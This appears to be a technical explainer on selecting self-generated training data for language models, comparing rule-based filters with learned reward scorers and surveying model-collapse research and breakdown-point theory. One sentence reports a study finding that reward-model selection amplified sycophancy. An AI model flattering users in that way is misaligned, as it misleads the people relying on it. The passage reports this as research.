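# Learned reward scoring versus rule-based filtering of self-generated training data

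## How models are trained on their own selected output

A language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution computed from the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, most of it written by people. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower material, such as answered questions, solved mathematics problems and recorded attempts at programming tasks. Language models now write much of this material. Material written by the model being trained, or by an earlier version of it, is called self-generated data.

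Developers rarely train on everything a model generates. A generator model writes many candidate samples, and a selector determines which ones are used for training. The selector may be a rule-based filter, which is a hand-written program, or a learned scorer, which is a model trained on examples or preferences. These two kinds of selector make different mistakes, which affect the data the next model trains on.

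Much depends on this step. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a training procedure with no new algorithms. The report credits essentially all of the model's gains to better synthesized data and practice environments, prepared with heavy filtering and removal of duplicates.

### One round

The usual name for the procedure is rejection sampling. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, calls it widely used and poorly documented, and notes that no standard implementation exists. The outline is still much the same everywhere:

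1. Developers choose prompts, the texts that the model has to respond to. Reusing the prompts from earlier training is easiest, though it can cause some overfitting.
2. The generator writes several responses to each prompt. It draws them at random, so they differ. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, drew four per prompt, and Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, drew 192.
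3. The selector goes through the responses and keeps some.
4. Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model assigns to the kept responses, exactly as it would if people had written them.
5. The new model becomes the generator, and the procedure starts again.

One pass through these steps is a round. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran several rounds with Google's PaLM 2 models on competition mathematics and programming problems, keeping only solutions that an automatic check marked correct. The resulting models did better than models fine-tuned on human-written solutions, although the gains shrank after a couple of rounds. In each round, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the original model again, using only data generated by the latest model. Fine-tuning the previous round's model instead gave similar results on the trained tasks, but the gains transferred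 much less well to other tasks.

Large developers combine such rounds with other training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a pipeline that alternates reinforcement learning with rejection sampling and fine-tuning. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the sampling stage collected about 600,000 reasoning samples and retained only correct responses. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for robots and other physical agents. Its developers kept about a million worked answers from one version of the model and used them to retrain a clean earlier checkpoint, which then went through another stage of reinforcement learning.

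*daVinci-Agency* (2026) directly tests the effect of selection on long tasks for AI agents. Two copies of the same model each trained on 1,181 self-generated samples. The copy trained on selected samples averaged 0.421 across the benchmarks, while the other averaged 0.205, which was worse than before training. Such a comparison can still mislead if the selector merely shrinks or rebalances the data, so a random selection of equal size is a useful control. *Dockerless* (2026) includes this control in a test on 16,000 recorded attempts at software tasks. A model trained on the top-ranked 4,000 scored 60.6 on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on a random 4,000 scored 58.2, a difference of only 2.4 points. Training on all 16,000 gave 58.8, which was no better than the model without this training.

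*K2-Horizon* (2026) used every recorded attempt in one phase of fine-tuning, without filtering for correctness. However, two other models, both strong, wrote that data, so the example provides little evidence about what happens when a model trains on its own mistakes. Lambert associates model collapse, a lasting loss of quality or diversity under repeated training on generated data, mostly with unfiltered output from a single model.

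### Rules and learned scorers

The simplest rule-based filter is an answer check. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with that solution. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes such checkers as large sets of hand-written rules about which expressions count as equal. A checker without the right rule will reject "180 minutes" where the solution has "3 hours".

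Code can be filtered by running tests on it. For *Marathoner* (2026), a larger model attempted 53,000 tasks through three different agent programs, and an attempt counted as a success only if the result passed every unit test (a small program that checks one piece of behavior). That left 40,820 attempts for training. Another model generated this data, but the filter works the same way on self-generated data. Many pipelines also have simpler rules that are not usually thought of as judgments of quality. Chaudhry's pipeline, for example, removed exact duplicates and gave a score of zero to any response that reached a length limit.

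The most common learned scorer is the reward model. Developers train it on comparisons to predict which of two responses people or a judge would prefer, and it then gives any response a numerical score. It needs no reference solution, so it can score essays or advice, which have no single answer to check against. The other common kind is a language model acting as a judge. It receives the question, the response, judging instructions and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a grade or a verdict. Huang and colleagues tried such judges on mathematics answers that rule-based checks had rejected, and the judges recovered many correct ones.

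### Pass marks and rankings

Learned scorers and rule-based filters can each give a pass or fail or produce a ranking. The judges in Huang and colleagues' study, for example, returned only a verdict of correct or incorrect, while the filter in *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a system for weather reporting, uses rules to rank responses. A response must first earn full credit from an answer check. The filter then keeps at most two responses per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter text.

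The choice between a pass mark and a ranking changes the data even when the scores stay the same. Lambert gives a small table of scores for five prompts with four responses each:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
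| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Keeping the best response to each prompt yields five samples, including the response to prompt 5 that scored 0.6. Keeping the best five responses overall drops prompt 5 and includes two responses to prompt 3. A pass mark of 0.75 leaves three samples, none of them for prompt 1 or 5.

Selecting the top-ranked responses to each prompt always keeps some, even if all of them are bad. A pass mark avoids that, but most of the data then comes from prompts the model already handles well. For example, Chaudhry started from 100 prompts, 34 of them hard for the model, and kept every distinct response with the right answer. Only 595 of the 7,961 kept samples came from the hard prompts.

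Best-of-n selection means drawing n responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Lambert uses "best-of-n" only for picking an answer to show a user, without changing the model. This report also uses the term when the model is then trained on the chosen response.

### Selecting data and rewarding a model

The same selector can also be used in reinforcement learning, where its score enters the training update directly. The model writes a response, the selector scores it, and the update makes that response more or less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, draws several responses to a prompt and compares each score with the group average. Failed responses therefore also contribute to training, whereas rejection sampling discards them.

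Chaudhry compared the two uses with the same answer checker, training a four-billion-parameter model on counting problems with a single integer answer. Fine-tuning on the kept responses from a single draw barely changed test accuracy, which went from 67.3% to 66.9%. GRPO reached 77.8% with the same prompts, and on two other sets of prompts it led by 8.4 and 9.2 points. Three rounds of rejection sampling, each drawing from the latest model, closed about 30% of the gap. The comparison covers one artificial task and one small model, but Chaudhry had tuned the fine-tuning setup over 27 runs and had not tuned GRPO.

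Xiong and colleagues found a much narrower gap on mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 23.6% before training reached 52.3% with plain rejection sampling and 56.1% with two technical corrections, compared with 56.3% with GRPO. The most likely reason for the difference is that Xiong and colleagues drew new responses from the current model throughout training, while Chaudhry's basic version drew once from the original model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical account consistent with this, in which training on successes alone is stable but keeps the new model close to the one that generated the samples, so further progress requires new samples.

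Xiong and colleagues also traced most of GRPO's advantage over a simpler reinforcement learning method to how it handles prompts on which every response is wrong. These responses all get the same score, so GRPO learns nothing from them and in effect filters them out of its training data.

Many of the best measurements of selectors come from reinforcement learning and apply to data selection by analogy. In both settings, a selector decides what the model learns from, and a response that wrongly gets a good score becomes more likely. The effect may differ in strength, however. Chaudhry's GRPO runs drew from an updated model 300 times, while the repeated rejection sampling did so three times. A model with a hundred times as many chances to adapt to a selector will probably find the selector's weaknesses sooner.

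### What selection does to the distribution

One formula describes all these selectors. Let p_old(x) be the probability that the generator writes sample x, and let w(x) be the chance, or more generally the weight, with which the selector keeps it. The generator writes x and the selector keeps it with probability p_old(x) · w(x). The share of all samples that survive is the average of w over everything the generator writes, E[w]. Dividing one by the other gives the share of x in the kept data, and an ideal learner, one that reproduces its training data perfectly, ends there:

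**p_new(x) = p_old(x) · w(x) / E[w]**

Singh and colleagues derive this with the reward in place of w. With a pass mark, w is 1 or 0. Ranking is more complicated because the chance of keeping a sample depends on the other samples it is compared with. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) covers the case in which someone draws K samples and picks one with probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is the sample's score. As K grows very large, the weight approaches e^r(x). A smaller K makes the selection weaker, and one round can never multiply any sample's probability by more than K.

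Only the ratios between the weights a selector gives to samples affect the result. A selector that discards half the samples at random wastes computing time and has no other effect. A sample that the generator would never write keeps a probability of zero whatever its weight, so selection only shifts probability among outputs the model can already produce. Consistent with this, Chaudhry's reinforcement learning runs made successes more reliable without adding new ones. With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 98.0% of 100 test problems before training, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

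Real learners depart from the ideal mainly on prompts they did not train on, which the formula does not cover. In Chaudhry's single-draw runs, every kept response was correct, so an ideal learner would have made no mistakes on the training prompts. On new problems, the share of randomly drawn responses that were correct rose from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. Part of that gain may come from tidier formatting, because a reward for merely stating an explicit answer raised the same figure to 60.3%.

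The weight also applies to whole samples, so every trait that accompanies a high score spreads with it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested rejection sampling with an independently trained reward model and found that it could suppress some kinds of bad behavior but systematically amplified sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

Two measures describe a selector's errors. Precision is the share of kept samples that are good, and recall is the share of good samples that the selector keeps. Take an example with invented numbers, in which a model writes 1,000 answers and 600 of them are correct:

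| | Rule-based filter | Learned scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers kept (of 600) | 516 | 552 |
| Wrong answers kept (of 400) | 5 | 61 |
| Recall | 86% | 92% |
| Precision | 99% | 90% |

The rule's figures resemble those Huang and colleagues measured for real answer checkers. In their tests, recall rose to 92% on one dataset when a model helped with the judging. The scorer's 90% precision is made up to show the contrast, whereas the precision of Huang and colleagues' combination of rules and a model stayed above 98%.

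The rule discards 84 correct answers, and the scorer keeps 61 wrong ones. If the next model is an ideal learner, the share of its answers that are correct will equal the filter's precision. That share rises from 60% to 99% with the rule and to 90% with the scorer. Recall does not affect it. If the rule had discarded its 84 correct answers at random, the only effect would be a smaller dataset.

Selectors make systematic errors, though. Suppose that 100 of the 600 correct answers use an unusual notation, and that all 84 correct answers the scorer rejects are among them. The notation then drops from 17% of the correct answers to 3%, and the next model will hardly use it. Suppose also that the 61 wrong answers the scorer keeps all come from a group of 100 that are long and sound confident. Such answers make up about 10% of both what the model wrote and what the scorer keeps. The scorer

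removes the other 300 wrong answers, so every mistake left in the training data is of the one kind it fails to catch.

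## What repeated training does when nothing is filtered

A selector that keeps everything gives every sample the same weight. The formula above then reduces to p_new(x) = p_old(x), and an ideal learner would copy its generator exactly every round. Real training does worse because the learner trains on a finite number of samples and reproduces even those imperfectly. This degradation is the baseline for judging a selector, which may slow it or speed it up.

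### Refitting a normal distribution

The simplest case uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, as the model instead of a neural network. The distribution has a mean μ and a variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). Each round consists of drawing n numbers from the model, calculating their mean and variance, and using these as the μ and σ² of the next model.

The standard way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed samples most probable. For a normal distribution these are the sample mean x̄ and the variance estimate s² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

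On average, this estimate is slightly too small. The squared distances of n samples from the true mean add up to nσ² on average. The fit, however, measures distances from x̄, which lies closer to the samples because it comes from them. That lowers the sum by n(x̄ − μ)², which averages σ². Hence:

**E[s²] = (nσ² − σ²) / n = σ² · (n − 1)/n**

The same loss recurs every round, so after k rounds the average variance is σ² · ((n − 1)/n)^k. With n = 100, each round removes 1% of the remaining variance. After a hundred rounds, 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original variance is left.

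Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the estimate, and the average variance then stays at σ² forever. Individual runs still collapse. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. Most runs therefore decline, while a few with very large variances hold up the average. For n = 100 and a starting variance of 1, the figures are approximately:

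| Rounds | Average, dividing by n | Median run, dividing by n | Average, dividing by n − 1 | Median run, dividing by n − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.13 |

In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) plotted 25 runs with n = 100, and the spread shrank towards zero in every run. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that averages over many runs offer little guidance because a developer normally has only one run.

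The mean moves as well. Each new mean differs from the previous one by a random amount with variance σ²/n, and later rounds don't correct the error. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, the average loss in variance equals the average squared distance of the mean from its starting point. After 100 rounds, the average variance has fallen from 1 to 0.37, and the average squared distance is 0.63. After enough rounds, the model produces nearly the same number every time, and chance determines which number.

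Something similar happens to words when a model reproduces the word frequencies in its training data. A word with probability 1/100 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the next 100 draws. If it does not appear, its probability becomes zero and it never returns. Suresh and colleagues prove that a word with λ occurrences in the original data survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). For 100 rounds, this lower bound is above 99.99% for a word that occurred 1,000 times, but only about 10% for a word that occurred ten times.

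All of this can be very slow. In the normal case, the number of rounds before collapse grows in proportion to n. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, estimate how long it takes a word-frequency model to produce only one outcome. They conclude that, with roughly a quadrillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. That estimate is for total collapse, but rare items disappear much earlier. Fine-tuning also uses far less data than the public web contains. The right n for a language model is unclear, because such a model pools information across prompts.

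### The experiments behind the alarm

The term "model collapse" comes from a May 2023 preprint by Shumailov and colleagues. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in July 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The paper describes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases, the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, the model settles on a distribution that looks little like the original, often with much less variety. Shumailov and colleagues attribute the process mainly to finite sampling, as in the example above. Models that cannot represent the true distribution and training methods that fit it imperfectly add further errors.

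In their language experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then used it to generate the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block of the articles, and fine-tuned the next model on the resulting dataset, which was as large as the original. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. According to Schaeffer and colleagues' reading of the 2023 version, perplexity then rose under repeated training, fell slightly and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

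In the most quoted result, the ninth-round model responded to a passage about medieval church towers by writing about jackrabbits with tails of various colors. When the training data for each round included a random 10% of the original articles, performance degraded only slightly. Shumailov and colleagues also tried to suppress the repetition with a penalty, which doubled perplexity.

This baseline is imperfect because the generator used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random, and so already selects for typical text. This selection probably contributed to the finding that later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability. It does not easily explain why those models also wrote some text that the first model would almost never have produced.

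The other early warning concerned images. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, first posted in July 2023, trained new image models from scratch in every round. Their main experiments used 70,000 photographs of faces and 60,000 handwritten digits. They compared three arrangements:

- With only generated images after the first round, both quality and diversity fell. By the tenth round the digits were illegible.
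- With the original images kept in the training set, the same decline happened more slowly.
- With new real images in every round, the models could settle at a stable level, which did not depend on how good the first model was. A modest amount of generated data even helped in some cases, but too much did harm.

Alemohammad and colleagues also varied what they call sampling bias. Users of image generators often trade variety for quality by picking out the best images by hand or adjusting a setting to keep the model close to its most typical output. With this bias, image quality held up or improved over the rounds, but diversity fell faster than without it, which would not have been visible from looking at images individually.

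### Replacing data and accumulating it

Most of these early experiments discarded the old data after each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested adding each round's output to the existing data. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round they generated a new collection of the same size and trained a new model from scratch. The error on test stories rose steadily when the new collection replaced the old one, but stayed level or fell slightly when the new collection was added to the old one.

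The accumulating models also had more data to train on, which could have explained the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the dataset grew just as fast but contained only generated stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. (The "real" stories in this experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the original data here means the data that the first model learned from, and not human writing.)

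A model of molecular shapes gave similar results. With a model of celebrity faces, accumulation only slowed the decline. The later models still produced a range of faces but seemed to stop generating details such as glasses and accessories.

Linear regression shows why accumulating data helps. The model learns d coefficients from T examples whose answers contain random noise of variance σ². In each later round, the fitted model supplies new answers for the same T inputs, again with noise. The first model's error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount, so after n rounds the error is n times as large.

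With accumulation, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the training set at that point. Their noise therefore moves the coefficients by 1/i of what it otherwise would, and because the error is squared, it adds 1/i². The total after n rounds is:

**Error = σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)**

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. This table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. The last row is for comparison and assumes that T is much larger than d:

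| Data used in each round | 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest generated data only | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Generated data only, in growing amounts | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data plus all generated data | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| Original data plus new real data | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The third row never falls below 1. The models that generate the answers learned about the true coefficients only from the original T examples, so adding more of their answers cannot correct the errors in the first fit. New real examples could, because their noise is independent and averages out. Accumulating data keeps the error from growing without limit, but after a hundred rounds the model is still somewhat worse than it was at the start. The slight gains in some of the language experiments are consistent with this, because those models also received more training steps as the data grew.

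Whether developers replace earlier training data or add to it depends on the stage of training. Schaeffer and colleagues call replacement highly unrealistic for pre-training, the first large stage, because developers don't delete existing internet data after training each model. In fine-tuning, Singh and colleagues did replace the data each round, but they also restarted from the original model. This limits drift because that model's parameters still carry what it learned from human text.

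### Whether more data still helps

Developers plan large training runs around scaling laws, which are formulas for how fast error falls as models and datasets grow. A model may be stable under repeated training and still lose this benefit. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, study that problem in a single round of linear regression with mixed data. A share p of the examples is synthetic, and the synthetic answers follow a slightly wrong rule. Let c² be the average squared gap between that rule and the true one. For a large number of examples n, the error is approximately:

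**Error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²**

The first term is ordinary noise, which shrinks as the dataset size n grows, while the second does not depend on n. With unlimited data, the fit settles on a weighted average of the two rules. This average is off by a fraction p of the gap between them, which gives a squared error of p²c². As long as the synthetic share stays fixed, more data cannot reduce the error below this level. Dohmatob and colleagues say that even 1% synthetic data can be enough to cause this.

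How soon the floor matters depends on the share of synthetic data. Suppose d = 100, σ² = 1 and c² = 1, where this value of c² means very poor synthetic data by the paper's standards. With 10% synthetic data, the floor is 0.01, and the noise term shrinks to that size at 10,000 examples. With 1%, the floor is a hundred times lower, at 0.0001, and the noise term reaches it only at a million examples. A small share of synthetic data therefore does little harm until the dataset is very large, although the largest developers do work with very large datasets.

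Giving synthetic examples less weight does not remove the floor in this analysis. As the dataset grows, the best weight for them approaches zero, which amounts to discarding them. This result assumes that all synthetic examples get the same reduced weight. A selector that removes incorrect examples would reduce c² itself, a case covered by the theorems on filtered data.

The evidence from language models is weaker than the theory. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of simple stories and synthetic versions generated by another GPT-2 model. The synthetic stories slowed the improvement from additional data, and the researchers predict that it would plateau with larger datasets. They also trained models of three sizes on synthetic stories alone. The larger models did better when trained on fewer than about 10 billion tokens and worse on more than about 30 billion, which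 suggests that a larger model can fit the generator's errors more closely.

The result also depends on c² staying the same as the dataset grows. If generators improve from one round to the next, the floor falls. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) starts from this floor and shows that synthetic data can also reduce bias, the part of the error that remains because the learner has not yet fully fitted the pattern.

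### Several events under one name

Gerstgrasser and colleagues find that keeping the real data avoids collapse, while Dohmatob and colleagues find that a small synthetic share is enough to cause it. They disagree mostly because they define collapse differently. With accumulation, the error of the regression models levels off about 64% above the first model's. Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't count this as collapse, since the error stays bounded, but it fits the definition Dohmatob and colleagues use in *Strong Model Collapse*, since more data no longer reduces the error.

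Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Four concern accuracy on real data: a catastrophic increase in error, any increase at all, an increase without limit, and a change in the scaling law. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) had proposed the last of these in *A Tale of Tails*. The other four concern the shape of the distribution: the variance shrinks to zero, whole groups of outputs disappear or blur together, rare cases disappear, or the model produces things that the original data would never contain.

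The same graph can therefore support opposite conclusions. In one experiment with faces, Alemohammad and colleagues found that the distance between generated and real images roughly doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They counted that as a failure because the distance had grown. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same figure as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the distance had stopped growing.

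The definition of collapse can also shift within a single paper. Shumailov and colleagues define it by lost tails and a changed distribution, then prove that the average distance between the fitted normal distribution and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from drift in the mean, not from the lost tails. The proof uses the variance estimate that divides by n − 1. With the maximum-likelihood estimate worked out above, the variance vanishes even faster, but the average squared drift of the mean never exceeds σ². The maximum-likelihood estimate therefore looks better when judged by average distance, even though it loses diversity sooner.

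Training on self-generated data can cause three problems that are useful to distinguish. A model can lose rare cases while its average accuracy stays the same, because rare cases contribute little to the average. It can lose accuracy, which ordinary tests detect. Or it can stop improving with more data, which can be detected only by training on datasets of different sizes. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the others or may make them worse. For example, the sampling bias used by Alemohammad and colleagues preserved quality but reduced diversity.

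Schaeffer and colleagues' own forecast depends on how collapse is defined. They do not expect a catastrophic or unlimited rise in error as long as real data remain available and data quality keeps improving. They do expect some rare material to disappear, but cannot say how much or how fast, and they leave open what will happen to scaling laws. Their forecast is about pre-training on web data, and they acknowledge that other settings may matter too. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that there is still no general definition of collapse.

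### Evidence from deployed models

The conditions for a feedback loop now exist on the web. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a projection that up to 74% of newly indexed pages may contain text that AI wrote or altered. The prevalence of AI text among top-ranked search results rose about fourfold between 2023 and 2025. The paper also criticizes the existing theory for assuming a single chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output, when thousands of models on the web draw on shared data and add to it.

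Evidence of damage is much thinner. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative industries, calls the published evidence "mixed" on whether recent models have drifted towards average output. Saachin Bhatt, the founder of an AI consultancy, told Techopedia in 2026 that there was no credible public evidence of such degradation in GPT, Gemini, Claude or Llama. That is one practitioner's opinion, but no published measurement among the 2026 work discussed here contradicts it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable, but only for models trained exclusively on synthetic data.

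Leading models have kept improving as generated text has spread across the web, which is hard to reconcile with a large general loss of accuracy. This improvement is much weaker evidence about rare cases, because most benchmarks barely test them. Deployed models are also not examples of unfiltered training, since their developers keep older human text and filter what they add. To isolate the effect of generated text, researchers would have to train large models whose training data differs only in its share of generated text, then test them on rare material.

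## How accurate a selector must be

Selection can remove errors from the training data, but selectors also make mistakes, so selection helps only if the selector is accurate enough. Several theoretical papers work out how accurate it must be in simple settings. Their results apply to both rule-based filters and learned scorers, because the papers describe a selector only by which samples it keeps.

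### The breakdown point

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analyze one round of training on a task with two possible labels, such as sorting email into spam and not spam. The inputs are real, but a generator writes the labels. Three numbers describe the process:

- p is the share of the generator's labels that are wrong.
- φ is the chance that the selector keeps a correct label, which is its recall.
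- ψ is the chance that the selector keeps a wrong label.

Of everything the generator writes, a share (1 − p)φ is correct and survives, and a share pψ is wrong and survives. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the kept data when (1 − p)φ is larger than pψ. Solving for p gives the highest error rate at which this still holds, the breakdown point:

**p\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)**

Feng and colleagues prove that a simple linear classifier trained on unlimited kept data matches the best possible classifier on every input if p is below p\*, and gives the opposite answer on every input if p is above p\*. The change is abrupt because the classifier must give each input a single label, and with unlimited data even a 51% majority determines that label.

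On data that is 90% correct, the ideal learner described earlier would be right only 90% of the time, while the classifier is right every time. A language model behaves somewhat like the ideal learner when we sample its answers at random, and more like the classifier when we always take its most probable answer.

The first two rows below apply the formula to the earlier example of 1,000 answers. The next three use error rates for real selectors from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. The reward model was tested on different data from the other two selectors.

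| Selector | φ | ψ | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based filter in the example | 0.86 | 0.0125 | 0.986 |
| Learned scorer in the example | 0.92 | 0.1525 | 0.858 |
| Rule-based answer check on mathematics | 0.896 | 0 | 1 |
| Language model judging mathematics | 0.838 | 0.336 | 0.714 |
| Reward model for mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM | 0.608 | 0.02 | 0.968 |
| No selection | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

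The reward model rejects 39% of correct answers, but its breakdown point is still much higher than the judge's because it accepts so few wrong ones. A strict enough learned scorer can therefore come close to a rule on this measure.

The generator in the example is wrong 40% of the time, which is below every breakdown point in the table, including the one for no selection. The choice of selector matters more on hard prompts. Suppose the generator gets only 50 of 1,000 answers right on such prompts, an error rate of 95%, and the selectors' error rates stay the same. The rule keeps 43 correct answers and about 12 wrong ones. The scorer keeps 46 correct answers and about 145 wrong ones, so most of its data for these prompts is wrong. The generator's error rate is now above the scorer's breakdown point but still below the rule's.

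### What the theorem assumes

With only two labels, all wrong answers to a question are the same. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so the correct one can be the most common even if it makes up only 30% of the data. The theorem is too pessimistic in that respect, but it becomes more realistic when a model repeatedly makes the same mistake.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data. A selector that keeps one correct answer in a thousand and no wrong ones has a perfect breakdown point of 1, but it would leave very little to train on. El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data*, repeat the analysis for datasets whose size is comparable to the number of input features, and let the generator distort the inputs as well as the labels. Accuracy then changes smoothly as the labels get worse, and the sudden jump appears only as a special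 case.

More data can hurt when the selector is imperfect. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the selector was a linear classifier tilted 15 degrees away from the correct one. Training on about 10,000 selected examples gave better results than training on more. This is likely because the first examples mostly reduce random error, while later ones move the new model toward the selector's tilt.

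The selector also has to make different mistakes from the generator. In the linear version of the theory, the selector labels each input itself and keeps the sample if its label matches the generator's. A selector identical to the generator would keep every sample, so the breakdown point would stay at 0.5 however accurate both were.

### Eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues tested the theory by training a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the five eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix. A computer can calculate these eigenvalues exactly. They used 200,000 training examples and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 1% of the exact values.

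When the model generated 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was correct for 60.4% of matrices. The candidate the model assigned the highest probability was correct for only 19.2%, slightly below the 20.2% it achieved with a single candidate. Without an outside check to choose among them, the extra candidates did not improve accuracy.

They then trained new models on up to 10 million of the generator's predictions. The selector kept every correct prediction and a chosen fraction of the wrong ones, so φ was 1 and ψ could be varied. Without selection, the new model was worse than the generator even when trained on 50 times as much data. With perfect selection, accuracy nearly doubled.

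The new model overtook the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, which corresponds to keeping roughly 54% of the wrong predictions. The generator is right 20.2% of the time, so its error rate is about 80%. Feng and colleagues describe the breakdown point as close to this error rate, as the theory predicts, but the match is loose. By the same figures, only about a third of the kept predictions were correct at that point. Accuracy rose steadily as selection improved, without a jump. Wrong eigenvalues scatter around the right ones and are often nearly correct, which may be why the model tolerated so many of them.

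The second test used news summaries. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with human-written summaries. It then summarized every article in the collection, and they compared three ways of selecting from the results:

- A reference check kept the summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. It worked best. Training on the top 12.5% gave a better model than training on all the human summaries.
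- Llama-3, a stronger model fine-tuned on the full collection, kept the summaries it found most probable. This did about as well as random selection.
- The generator itself kept the summaries it found most probable, and the resulting model was better than the generator.

The reference check had an advantage because it and the final test both counted words shared with human summaries. Llama-3's poor result is more surprising, since Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the generator. Evidently, a model can be good at a task without being good at ranking another model's attempts at it. Feng and colleagues suggest that self-selection favored examples that were easy to learn. They also point out that the selected data included articles the generator had not been trained on, so its improvement did not come purely from its own judgment.

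Feng and colleagues calculated breakdown points for the three selectors, and the order of these points matched the order of the results. A developer could therefore estimate p\* before doing any training, although this requires a sample with known good answers. For tasks without a single right answer, Feng and colleagues replace "correct" with a similarity score between 0 and 1.

### Less variance, more bias

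The breakdown point applies to a single round in which only the labels contain errors. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study repeated rounds in which the errors come from the generator's imperfect fit. Their main results concern linear regression and build on a simpler case with one unknown number.

Suppose a model estimates an unknown average from 100 real measurements with a variance of 1, so its expected squared error is 1/100. It then generates a very large set of numbers from a normal distribution centered on its estimate. A selector keeps those within 1 of some center, and the average of the kept numbers becomes the next estimate.

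If the estimate is above the selector's center, the upper limit cuts off more numbers than the lower one, and the average of what remains moves down. With this range, each round leaves about 29% of the distance to the center. Let c be the distance between the selector's center and the true average. After one round:

**Error ≈ 0.29² · (1/100) + (0.71 · c)²**

The first term is the variance that remains. It is only about 8% of the original error, because pulling every estimate towards the same point removes most of the luck in the first 100 measurements. The second term is bias, which appears because that point may be wrong. Selection improves the estimate when it removes more variance than it adds bias. This table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's:

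| Distance from the selector's center to the truth | Start | 1 round | 2 rounds | Many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4 |

In the third row, the first round removes 41% of the error, and later rounds bring all of it back. A developer who measured progress after one round would conclude that the selector works and might keep going. The best time to stop depends on c, which the developer usually doesn't know.

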